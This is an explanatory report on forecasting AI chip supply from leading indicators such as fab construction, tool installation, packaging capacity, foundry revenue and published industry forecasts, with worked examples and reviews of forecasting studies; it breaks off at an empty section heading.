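# Leading indicators of semiconductor production ramps and AI chip supply

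## How AI chips are made and how long each stage takes

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). The package contains one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Very few companies can make these parts or join them together, so the supply of accelerators grows only as fast as those companies expand. Much of that expansion is publicly visible in building permit applications, machine orders, revenue reports and cross-border shipments, often months or years before more chips appear. Figures from these activities can serve as leading indicators, which are observable quantities that regularly change before the quantity being forecast does.

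Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, estimates in the methodology of its AI Chip Components dataset that accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used $3.2 billion of components in the first quarter of 2024 and $17.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that rise reflects more expensive chips with more memory rather than more chips. What an outsider could have seen before output rose, and how much they could have concluded from it, depends first on the order of the manufacturing steps and how long each one takes.

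### From wafer to finished accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which had largely replaced its older Hopper generation in production by the end of 2025, are a good example of how AI chips are made. Nvidia designs the chips and hires other companies to make them. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which draws on Nvidia's annual report, Nvidia's foundries (companies that make chips to other companies' designs) are TSMC and Samsung. Its memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and its contractors include Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet.

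A Blackwell processor die begins on a blank silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across, in a TSMC wafer plant, or fab. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer, shining light through a mask to print each layer's pattern. *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the electronic components trade association ECIA, gives the usual pace as 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. Blackwell's process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family, and the 5 nm process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. At that pace, 81 mask layers would take 81 to 122 days, or roughly 12 to 17 weeks.

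Other estimates are similar. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* (October 2021) put production time for a 5 nm wafer at about three months and expected 3 nm to take much longer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 account by the US Semiconductor Industry Association that gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Thirteen weeks is a reasonable working figure for a 5 nm wafer, but production takes longer when a plant is full. EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, and the queues lengthen when orders exceed capacity.

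Testers then check the dies on the finished wafer, and saws cut them apart. Epoch estimates that this takes another one to four weeks. Meanwhile, one of the three memory companies makes the HBM by stacking several memory dies. The ECIA guide puts the most advanced memory in the same class of complexity as the most advanced processors, so the memory wafers probably also need months in a fab. The stacks must be ready before the next step can begin.

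That step is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's process for joining dies and memory on one base. A shortage of it limited accelerator output for part of 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes the main variant at the time. TSMC first makes an interposer, a silicon wafer that carries wiring and vertical copper connections but no transistors. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer, fills the gaps with resin and grinds the underside down to about 100 micrometres to expose the copper. It then cuts the interposer wafer into separate packages and mounts each one on a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board. Other packaging companies offer similar processes but have to buy the interposer from a foundry. TSMC holds roughly 90% of the advanced packaging market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply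 chain.

Chips are therefore not always finished where their wafers are made. TSMC has made Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but the dies still had to travel to Taiwan to be packaged with HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*. Engineers test the processor dies and memory separately, then test the GPU again as the parts come together. A new design can make testing take much longer, and Blackwell GPUs reportedly take three to four times longer to test than Hopper (Tom's Hardware, *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3x to 4x longer to test than Hopper*).

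Epoch AI estimates that the logic wafer, which carries the processor dies, is completed about 10 weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, with a range of 8 to 14. Packaging starts about 8 weeks before sale, with a range of 6 to 10. The two-week gap is consistent with the time needed to test and cut the wafer. Epoch labels the 10-week figure "logic die fabrication", but defines it as the time from the completed wafer to the sale, not the time spent in the fab. Its FAQ for the same dataset gives 12 weeks instead of 10, which suggests that the figure is rough.

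The fab adds another 13 weeks, so work on the wafer starts about 23 weeks, or a little over five months, before the sale. The total is 20 weeks if every stage takes the shortest time in its range and 31 weeks if every stage takes the longest.

Since most public data are quarterly, Epoch also converts the lags into quarterly shares. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, a 10-week lag means that 10/13 of the wafers behind those sales, or 77%, came out of the fab in the previous quarter. For packaging and HBM, Epoch assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale. The eight weeks cover packaging, assembly and final testing, so the method allows no time for finished accelerators to sit in a warehouse. That is reasonable for Blackwell during a shortage but not for a chip that loses its market, a case for which Epoch makes separate adjustments.

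### Capacity, yield, output and revenue

Public figures about chip supply refer to different quantities. A newspaper may report a plant's capacity while an earnings release gives revenue, and neither is a count of chips. The table follows one month's wafers through a hypothetical supply chain in which each wafer holds 50 dies and each accelerator needs two. The numbers are invented, but both yields are within the ranges Epoch uses.

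| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The most a plant can process in a period | 10,000 wafers a month |
| Utilisation | The share of capacity in use | 80%, or 8,000 wafers |
| Die yield | The share of dies that work | 75%, or 300,000 of 400,000 dies |
| Packaging yield | The share of packages that work | 96% of 150,000 packages |
| Output | Working accelerators made | 144,000 |
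| Shipments | Accelerators sent to customers by the end of the quarter | 120,000 |
| Recognised revenue | Sales that the designer may enter in its accounts for the quarter | $3.3 billion, from 110,000 accelerators at $30,000 each |

The difference between shipments and revenue is 10,000 accelerators in transit, which customers have not yet taken over. Another 24,000 are in the designer's inventory. An estimate based only on the plant's capacity and the number of dies per wafer, assuming a full plant and perfect yields, would have been 250,000 accelerators, which is 74% too high. If die yield rose from 75% to 85%, the same 8,000 wafers would produce 163,200 accelerators with no change to the plant.

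Epoch runs the calculation in the other direction, from accelerators to wafers:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Here "dies per wafer" means the number of sets of dies on each wafer, where a set is the dies needed for one accelerator. The example has 25 sets per wafer, and 144,000 ÷ (25 × 0.75 × 0.96) equals the original 8,000 wafers.

At $17,500 a wafer, Epoch's middle estimate for 5 nm, the 8,000 wafers bring TSMC $140 million. TSMC records revenue when wafers leave its fabs, as SemiAnalysis noted in 2021, so it records this sale about 10 weeks before the designer sells the accelerators.

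The same rule explains why people often expect chips too soon after a company announces "volume production". In October 2021 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that 3 nm mass production would begin in the second half of 2022 but would not bring in revenue until the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take so long to get through the fab. A forecaster who counted chips from the announced production date would have been at least a quarter early.

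### From building site to volume production

All of this assumes that the fab already exists. To add one, a company secures a site and permits, puts up the building, fits out the cleanroom (the filtered space where the machines work), installs the machines, qualifies the process and begins volume production, in that order. Qualifying the process means showing that the plant can make chips to specification. This step includes risk production, a trial stage with real products. According to SemiAnalysis, risk production generally starts about a year before volume production of a new process.

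The timeline for TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan, its first 5 nm plant, is unusually clear. AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)* reported that TSMC broke ground on 26 January 2018, began installing more than 1,300 machines a year later and finished installing them in eight months. Risk production followed, and volume production began in the second quarter of 2020, about 28 months after groundbreaking. The first 5 nm shipments came in the third quarter, consistent with a three-month fab time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* described the plant as designed for about a million wafers a year.

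Fab 18 doesn't provide a figure for how long permits take, but TSMC's fourth Arizona fab offers a rough guide. TSMC was still applying for permits to build it in January 2026 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and site preparation had begun by late July (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The timeline below combines these durations with the manufacturing lags and counts back from the first sale of accelerators containing the new plant's dies.

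| Step | Typical duration | Begins before first sale | Public signals around this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 months | 39 months | Land purchases, permit applications, spending plans |
| Building and cleanroom | 12 months | 33 months | Construction progress, power and water works, equipment orders |
| Tool installation | 8 months | 21 months | Equipment makers' sales, machine imports |
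| Qualification | 8 months | 13 months | Reported capacity plans, customers' purchase commitments |
| Volume production: first wafers in the fab | 3 months | 5 months | Company announcements, inventories of unfinished chips |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | Foundry revenue |
| Packaging, assembly and final test | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Packaging capacity in use, memory trade |
| Sale | | 0 | Designers' revenue, exports of chips and servers |

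The ramp, the period in which output climbs to its planned level, begins with the first sale. Some signals appear much earlier than their row in the table suggests. TSMC said in January 2026 that customers now engage with it at least two to three years in advance, so a purchase commitment can be reported while the building is still a frame. Packaging and memory plants go through the same steps in the same order, but with different machines.

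Fab 18 was quick, but some plants have opened well behind schedule. The second fab in Arizona shows that there can be a long gap between construction and tool installation even without a delay. TSMC described its construction as complete in January 2026, but Chen reported in July that the machines would move in only in the fourth quarter. Satellite images would have shown a finished building most of a year before it was ready for tools. The remaining work should go faster than at Fab 18, probably helped by the fab's use of 3 nm technology that TSMC already runs in Taiwan. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report by 张 (Zhang) on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, gave the third quarter of 2027 as the new date for volume production, which leaves less than a year for installation and qualification together.

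Published figures for the time it takes to build a fab range from under two years to seven, mostly because they start and stop the clock at different points:

- An analysis by VerWey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses for its own assumptions, found 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region.
- Wei told analysts on the April 2026 earnings call of TSMC (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.
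- The sum of Wei's two figures matches the three to five years in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).
- In July 2026, TSMC (2026) gave five to seven years for its next process, A14, counting from the development of the technology itself.

For chip supply over the next two or three years, the useful lead time is the one measured from groundbreaking or tool installation. TSMC entered 2026 with plans to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plants and equipment. That lead time also explains why Wei, as reported by TrendForce, expected the money to add little to output in 2026 and only marginally more in 2027.

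Chipmakers can also add capacity without a new building. Global Semi Research described a plan to refit TSMC's Fab 15B to process another 25,000 wafers a month within a year, using the cleanroom and workforce already there. That equals the output of a mid-sized plant in TSMC's classification, which runs from about 10,000 wafers a month to more than 100,000. TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work. Tracking only construction sites would miss both changes, though equipment orders might reveal the extra capacity.

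### Chips made and chips in use

"AI chip supply" can mean accelerators made in a period or accelerators installed and powered in data centres, and the two can differ greatly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 of its H20 accelerators, a version for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted exports in April 2025. Making them had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity, but they did not appear in that period's sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025.

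An accelerator that has been sold still needs a server, a building and electricity before it can be used. Asked in July 2026 whether slow data centre construction could leave TSMC's chips idle, Wei said the company checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory. From here on, "output" means the number of accelerators made, which is what factory signals help to estimate. A forecast of working computing power would need separate evidence about power supplies and data centre construction.

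## What makes a signal a leading indicator, and how to test one

Accelerators are produced in a fixed order of stages, so a change at one stage usually reaches the next after a delay. Economists call an indicator leading if it changes before the quantity of interest, coincident if it changes at about the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. For accelerator output, orders for factory machines lead, the use of packaging capacity roughly coincides, and the designer's revenue lags slightly because the designer can only sell an accelerator after it is made.

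Whether a signal is a leading indicator depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. TSMC's revenue from logic wafers leads Nvidia's accelerator sales by about 10 weeks, but it lags the start of work on the same wafers by about 13. Publication delays shorten the lead. If a foundry publishes its revenue three weeks after each quarter ends, the figure gives about seven weeks' warning of accelerators made from wafers sold in the quarter's last days, but it comes 16 weeks after the quarter's first wafers were sold, when the accelerators made from them are already on sale.

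A forecast can give a level (200,000 accelerators next quarter), a growth rate (25% more than this quarter) or a turning point (when output stops rising). A signal may predict one of these well and another poorly. If machine imports always fell two quarters before chip output, but fell by 5% before one downturn and 50% before another of the same size, they would predict a downturn's timing well but its depth poorly. A level forecast also needs an accurate estimate of current output. If that estimate is 20% too low, next quarter's forecast will be 20% too low even if the growth rate is exactly right.

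### From capacity to output

The case for forecasting chips from factories is a short argument:

1. Output cannot exceed capacity.
2. Capacity takes a known time to build.
3. Outsiders can see the building work.
4. So the building work they see predicts later output.

The first premise is true by definition, but only for wafers. The number of working chips on each wafer changes over time, as the economist Kenneth Flamm explained at the National Research Council's *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries* (2004). Chipmakers typically shrink a product's die two or three times during its life, which fits more dies on each wafer, and the share of dies that work rises as engineers gain experience. Both changes raise the limit on chip output without adding wafer capacity. A new design that needs more silicon for each accelerator lowers that limit.

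Capacity figures can also describe the wrong plants. Flamm pointed out that the often-quoted figures of 40% to 80% capacity use, which led people to assume the chip industry had plenty to spare, mixed old plants with new ones. Between 1997 and 2001, plants near the leading edge typically ran at 90% to 97% of capacity while demand was strong. Even in the 2001 downturn, the very newest processes ran as close to full as they could. This supports using capacity figures for the most advanced chips. Blackwell's process is no longer TSMC's newest, however, so a forecaster still has to check how full those plants are.

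The time needed to build capacity is known only roughly. Flamm gave one to two years for a fab, but TSMC's plans and estimates range from a year or less for a refit to as much as five years for a new fab and its ramp. If output doubles annually, an error of one year can make the forecast for a given date wrong by a factor of two.

Outsiders can easily see new buildings, and SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, publishes machine sales. It reported that sales of chip-testing equipment rose 55.3% in 2025. The purpose of the work is harder to see. A refit inside an existing cleanroom doesn't show up in satellite images, and industry-wide equipment sales include machines for phone and car chips. Forecasts of equipment sales are weaker evidence still, because the machines haven't been delivered yet. SEMI's forecast of $15.3 billion in test equipment sales for 2026 was much higher than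 the one it made at the end of 2025.

Even if all three premises held exactly, they would establish only a ceiling: output will be no higher than the new capacity allows. Getting from the ceiling to a forecast requires further assumptions:

accelerators = wafer capacity × utilisation × share of wafers used for accelerators × sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

A hypothetical foundry doubles its accelerator capacity from 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month. With 25 sets of dies per wafer, a die yield of 75% and a packaging yield of 96%, its maximum output rises from 180,000 accelerators a month to 360,000. If customers order enough to fill only 60% of the larger plant, it makes 216,000. If die yield improves to 85% and the plant is full, it makes 408,000. If the company also moves 5,000 wafers a month of phone-chip capacity to accelerators, output reaches 510,000. An outsider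 watching only the plant's construction could not tell these outcomes apart.

Output therefore falls below the ceiling when capacity sits idle, and the ceiling itself rises when yields improve or manufacturers shift capacity from other products. Packaging and memory have their own ceilings, and the lowest one limits the number of finished accelerators. The scarcest stage's capacity predicts output best during a shortage, when that stage runs full. Once supply catches up, orders matter more. Flamm warned that this can happen just as a new fab opens, because the demand that justified it may have faded during construction.

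### Testing an indicator

An indicator's lead time is the interval between a change in the signal and the matching change in output. The average can be misleading if individual cases vary widely. *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries* (Tan and Mathews, 2007), a study of chip, computer and display cycles, compared turning points in chip sales and chip prices from the mid-1970s onwards. Sales turned first seven times, by an average of 2.7 quarters. Prices turned first five times, by an average of 4.4 quarters, and the two turned together four times. Sales tended to lead before the 1990s and prices later, so a rule based on the early data would usually have been wrong in the later period.

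Forecasters also need to count false alarms, which are signals with no event after them, and misses, which are events with no signal before them. Suppose the book-to-bill ratio, which compares equipment makers' new orders with their sales, fell below 1 on eight occasions, and chip output declined after five of them. The other three signals were false alarms. This count depends on what qualifies as a decline, so forecasters have to define that before the test. Tan and Mathews required every upturn and downturn to last at least three quarters and found six chip cycles. A five-month minimum would have given them ten. With four more downturns, some false alarms would be counted as successes.

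Another common test, Granger causality, is used to check whether a signal's past values improve a forecast that already uses past output. Machine orders fail if they only repeat information already in recent output. Passing means that the signal adds information, not that it causes the change in output. For example, a foundry may buy machines because it expects strong demand, so the orders come before the sales, but the expected demand explains both. Two series can also each improve forecasts of the other.

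Most of these tests are too easy to pass if the forecaster builds and judges the model on the same data, because a model with enough variables can fit almost any past data. An out-of-sample test avoids this by fitting the model to data up to some date, forecasting the next period, then moving the date forward and repeating. Ideally, each forecast uses the figures that were public at the time, before later revisions.

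The errors can then be averaged in several ways. Mean absolute error ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low, and mean absolute percentage error does the same with each miss as a share of the outcome. Mean squared error gives large misses more weight: one miss of 20 counts as much as four misses of 10. None of these numbers has much meaning alone, because some series are easier to forecast than others. A skill score compares the forecast with a naive one that needs no indicator:

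skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the naive forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the naive forecast scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The table gives an invented example, in thousands of accelerators. Output was 80 and then 100 in the two quarters before the example starts.

| Quarter | Actual output | Forecast from an indicator | Naive: no change | Naive: same increase as last quarter |
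|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 130 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 150 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| 3 | 160 | 170 | 150 | 180 |
| 4 | 200 | 190 | 160 | 170 |
| Mean absolute error | | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The indicator has a skill of 0.60 against the no-change forecast (1 − 10/25) but only 0.33 against the forecast that repeats the last increase (1 − 10/15). With squared errors, the scores become 0.87 and 0.71, so the same four forecasts can look mediocre or excellent depending on the baseline and the error measure. When a product's output is rising quickly, "no change" is a very weak baseline, and a forecaster who beats it may have noticed only that output is rising.

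### Statistical studies of the chip cycle

Economists have mostly applied these tests to world chip sales in dollars, for which monthly figures go back decades. Their usual tool is a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations in which each variable depends on recent past values of all the variables. A VAR with many variables needs a lot of data, so several studies use Bayesian versions, which combine the data with a starting assumption about the coefficients. This usually reduces the risk of fitting the model to chance movements in a short data series.

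*Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators* (Chow and Choy, 2006) responds to the complaint that the industry's indicators always give mixed signals by combining measures of expectations, orders, inventories and prices in one model. The data ran from February 1992 to January 2005, and the indicators were the NASDAQ share index, new orders, the US ratio of shipments to inventories and producer prices, according to the literature summary in *Human vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2025). Chow and Choy checked the indicators with Granger tests and then forecast sales out of sample. Their Bayesian VAR forecast sales more accurately than a closely related Bayesian model, a model that used a single composite index of the indicators, and one that used only past sales. It also predicted the turning points of the boom and bust around 2000.

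That is good evidence that indicators can help, but it comes largely from one unusually large cycle. The choice of model also mattered. In an earlier version of the work, Choy and Chow (2004) found that an ordinary VAR beat the model based on past sales but was only about as good as the composite index.

Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2013), in *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles*, examined sales from January 1991 to June 2010 alongside inventories, equipment orders, chip companies' share prices and wider economic measures. They found that in the short run, sales often affected the indicators as well as the reverse. Equipment orders can therefore rise because sales have just risen, which makes them partly a lagging indicator. Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2014), in *Semiconductor industry cycles*, compared many methods of forecasting sales over the same period and again found Bayesian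 models more accurate than ordinary vector autoregressions (VARs) and models of a single series. For turning points, they recommended models that switch between separate "growth" and "decline" states, so the best method for forecasting the level of sales was not necessarily the best for spotting a downturn.

Tan and Mathews tested whether wafer capacity leads sales. They removed inflation, seasonal effects and the long-term trend from quarterly data, then compared the remaining cycles in sales and capacity between 1994 and 2004. Sales turned first at all six turning points, by an average of 2.4 quarters. Annual capital spending peaked in 1984, 1988, 1995 and 2000, the same years as sales. This suggests that chipmakers invested when business was good and the new capacity came later.

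Their Granger tests appear to contradict this. Past capacity helped to explain sales, but past sales did not significantly help to explain capacity. This result and the earlier finding can both be true if new capacity arrives after sales have peaked and then affects later sales, for instance by creating a glut. Capacity accounted for about 30% of the variance in the sales cycle in forecasts six quarters ahead, but only about 2% at ten quarters. The sample was tiny for a model with five lags of each of five variables, since every equation needed 26 coefficients from at most 40 quarters of data. Removing the trend also took out long-run growth, which is most of what a forecaster of AI chips wants to know.

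*Production Forecasting of Taiwan's Technology Industrial Cluster* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2005) forecast the value of Taiwan's chip production from its own past values and those of two related industries, computer components and computers. The data covered 40 quarters, from 1994 to 2003, and each forecast used the previous 20. One quarter ahead, the ordinary vector autoregressions (VARs) had errors 1.2 to 2.2 times those of a no-change forecast, so their skill was negative. The Bayesian VARs had errors 0.76 to 0.82 times those of the no-change forecast, a skill of roughly 0.2, and predicted the direction of change correctly 75% to 80% of the time.

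The size of that gap is hard to explain. The Bayesian version starts from a deliberately vague assumption, so the paper's forecast formula reduces to ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a plain VAR. Given the same data, the two should produce identical forecasts one quarter ahead. The published ratios also imply that the no-change forecast had an error of about 0.14 (in logarithms) in the tests of the older models and 0.12 in the tests of the new ones, so the test data may differ.

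Their comparison with professional forecasts is easier to interpret. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute missed the annual growth of chip production by an average of 15.5 percentage points from 1996 to 2003, even though it published its forecasts in the second quarter of the year being forecast. The Bayesian models missed by 8 to 10 points. The models' forecasts for 1996 to 1998 came from an earlier version of the paper, but without those years the models still missed by 7 to 11 points and the institute by 15. Production grew 62.7% in 2000, far more than the institute's forecast of 31.7% or the models' forecasts of 37% to 50%. The institute and the models all forecast a fall for 2001, ranging from 12% to 31%, and production fell 29.8%.

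Errors also grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. The best Bayesian model was typically wrong by about 9% one quarter ahead and 23% four quarters ahead. *Forecasting the semiconductor industry cycles by bootstrap prediction intervals* reasonably concludes that a single-number forecast of chip sales is often of limited value and that forecasters should give a range. Its own ranges extend 24 months ahead, although the model behind them has 11 variables and only 92 months of data.

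### The accuracy of published forecasts

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) collects sales figures from chipmakers and publishes widely used forecasts. Industry experts agree on a forecast at meetings in May and November, and an algorithm updates it in February and August. Steinmeister and Pauly knew of no earlier systematic evaluation of such forecasts. Their study, which first appeared in 2024, compared the WSTS forecasts with those of eight statistical and machine-learning models, and with the median of those eight forecasts, in 110 product categories from January 2018 to August 2023.

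The models used only past sales of the category they were forecasting, which covered between 92 and 392 months by the end of the test. Each model was repeatedly fitted to the data up to a given month, then used to forecast up to three months ahead. The test period included 11 expert forecasts and 12 algorithmic updates. The table shows how the best model on each measure performed relative to the experts.

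| Error measure | Three months ahead | Two months ahead, with one more month of data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 33% higher | 36% lower |
| Mean absolute error | 17% higher | 28% lower |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 9% higher | 39% lower |

At three months, the experts won on every measure and had the most accurate forecast in nearly half the categories. But they met in the middle of the quarter they were forecasting and probably knew their own companies' sales for its first month. When Steinmeister and Pauly gave the models the official figures for that month, the three best had 32% to 36% less squared error than the experts. The experts then came first in only 7% to 13% of categories.

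Much of the improvement comes from having only two months left to forecast once the first month of a quarter is known. Steinmeister and Pauly note that this alone should reduce squared error by about a third, which would lower the best model's score from 1.33 to 0.89, where the experts score 1. The actual score was 0.64, so starting the forecast a month later helped as well. The comparison may slightly favor the models, since WSTS released the first month's figures at the same time as the experts' forecast, not before it.

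Simple models that extend past trends and seasonal patterns did about as well as the best machine-learning model and much better than the worst. The experts had no special advantage in categories with short histories, where one might expect judgement to matter most. WSTS's algorithmic updates were weaker than its expert forecasts. At three months, the best model had 66% less squared error than the updates, although its percentage error was 1% higher, which suggests the updates did badly in a few large categories.

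These results are weak evidence about forecasting capacity several years ahead. The forecasts were made three months ahead, and an advanced wafer spends longer than that in the fab, so the plants and most of the wafers already existed. The models used no information about construction, machines or packaging, and they predicted revenue, which also changes with prices. A test of three-year forecasts would also need a much longer record, because the 68 months in this study are too few for two non-overlapping three-year periods.

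A more recent study does use supply chain information, but its horizon is almost as short. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) forecasts the revenue, inventory and profitability of 116 chip firms one and two quarters ahead. Its model combines company accounts with trade figures, news events and disasters, and passes information between customers and suppliers in a network of 15,186 companies. Hur and Samtani trained and tuned the model on data from 2010 to mid-2023 and tested it on the six quarters to the end of 2024.

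One quarter ahead, the model's average revenue error was $173.8 million per firm, 23.6% lower than the best alternative's. Two quarters ahead, it was $282.1 million, only 4.4% lower. For inventory, the model's error was 5.6% lower one quarter ahead and 7.7% lower two quarters ahead. These results come from a single run without significance tests, and the comparison doesn't include a no-change forecast, so the skill score is unknown. Knowledge of suppliers may help, but most of its advantage for revenue was gone at two quarters. Hur and Samtani point out that chipmakers commit to capacity years in advance and that a forecast this short "cannot create supply".

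WSTS's annual forecasts, which cover a longer period, were too low for both 2024 and 2025. In the spring of 2024, WSTS (2024) expected sales of $611 billion for that year, but they reached about $628 billion. In mid-2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market show continued growth in Q2 2025* (2025) confirmed the spring forecast for 2025. By December, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) had raised that forecast by nearly $45 billion to $772 billion, which was still below the final total of $792 billion given in Jewell's *AI Drives Strong Semiconductor Market in 2025-2026* (2026).

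The same December forecast put the 2026 market at $975 billion, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor market approaches $1 trillion in 2026*. Six months later, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) raised the forecast to $1.51 trillion. After the second quarter, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) calculated $1.655 trillion for the year.

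| Date of WSTS forecast | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome or latest figure | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 2024 | $611 billion | $628 billion | 3% |
| Mid-2025 | 2025 | about $727 billion | $792 billion | 8% |
| December 2025 | 2025 | $772 billion | $792 billion | 3% |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $975 billion | $1,655 billion | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | 2026 | $1,510 billion | $1,655 billion | 9% |

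All five forecasts were too low, and the one made before its year began was by far the worst. When WSTS made that forecast in December 2025, it expected 2025 sales to be 22% higher than in 2024. A naive forecast that repeated this growth would have given $942 billion for 2026. Measured against the latest figure, the WSTS forecast missed by $680 billion and the naive one by $713 billion, a skill of 0.05. This is a single forecast in an extraordinary year, but the experts' knowledge of their own order books made it barely more accurate than repeating the previous year's growth.

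Memory accounts for most of the miss. Gartner (2026), whose August forecast for the whole market was about $100 billion below WSTS's, expected memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026. That increase is more than four-fifths of the growth in all chip sales. Memory makers could not have built enough plants in a year to produce nearly four times as many chips, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. Hur and Samtani cite an expected price rise of 50% in a single quarter. A forecaster who based a 2026 forecast on memory factories could have predicted the number of chips correctly and still missed the revenue by hundreds of billions of dollars.

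## Fab construction, power and water works

Construction is the earliest physical sign of new chip capacity. However, a company doesn't have to fill a finished building with machines, so the opening date can still move by years.

### What outsiders can see before a plant opens

News of "a new fab" can refer to any of five stages. An announcement is only a stated intention, while a groundbreaking means that work on the site has started. A finished shell is a building with no production machines. An equipped cleanroom has its machines but may not yet make chips that customers will accept. A qualified line has shown that it can make such chips and is ready for volume production.

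Even official statistics group these stages into broad categories. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts 1,433 fabs, of which 54 are planned, 53 are under construction and 1,326 are in production. "Planned" covers plants that will break ground next quarter and some that won't for five years or more. "Under construction" covers both half-built shells and cleanrooms full of machines, and "in production" includes fabs making their first trial wafers.

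The table shows how far ahead of volume production each stage usually comes. The ranges draw on Fab 18 and several American and Taiwanese plants, some of which have not opened yet.

| Stage | Public evidence | Months before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Company statements, land purchases | 32 to 47, as planned |
| Review and permits | Air permits, building filings | 34 to 38 |
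| Groundbreaking | Ceremonies, site photographs | 22 to 30 |
| Cleanroom fit-out | Contractors' order books | 16 to 28 |
| Finished shell | Satellite images | 16, if machines follow at once |
| Tool move-in | Ceremonies, occupancy certificates | 9 to 26 |
| Equipped cleanroom | Reports of trial runs | About 8 |

Land purchases are the weakest signal. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) notes that chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first so that they can expand later. Permit files are more specific. American fabs need air-quality permits before construction, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* describes these permits as a major source of delay.

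Local filings can also reveal work inside an existing plant. In June 2026 Samsung registered a $150,000 job at its Austin fab on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). Samsung planned to remove one machine and make space for another, starting five months later, in November. The project's name includes "Capa Up", probably short for "capacity up".

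Power and water works are better indicators of a plant's size. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. If an American home uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the fab's steady load is about 60 megawatts. A 180-megawatt connection could supply at most three such fabs, or fewer if they use a newer process that needs more power.

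A factory can't open until the same works are finished, because its machines can't run without them. SemiVision Research, in *From Rice Fields to AI Chips*, warns that the greater danger is often that a fab will be finished before its utilities. But works that serve a whole industrial park are hard to tie to one factory. For example, the reservoirs and wastewater plant at TSMC's packaging site in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, will support a 90-hectare development that won't be complete until about 2031.

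Satellite images can show a building's progress from foundations to roof, but not the cleanroom inside. Contractors' order books provide some of that information. Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs, puts the cost of the building at $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest. A large cleanroom contract therefore suggests that several times as much spending on machines may follow. If the contractor doesn't name the customer, though, the cleanroom could be for car chips instead of AI chips.

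Tool move-in is a much stronger signal because the machines account for most of the cost. TSMC did not publicise the arrival of the first machines at its Kaohsiung fab on 26 November 2024, but Taiwan News and other outlets reported the ceremony, and the mayor confirmed that he had been invited. Toolmakers hear about a project even earlier. *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Samsung had asked them for safety paperwork for its second fab in Taylor, Texas, months before construction was due to begin. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* gives 2029 as the target for trial production there.

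A week before Wang's report, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory* (Farooqui, 2026) cited the town's mayor as saying that the foundation work was largely done. Both reports can be true if Samsung counts only above-ground work as construction. A recent photograph of the site would probably settle the question.

### Why a finished shell can stay empty

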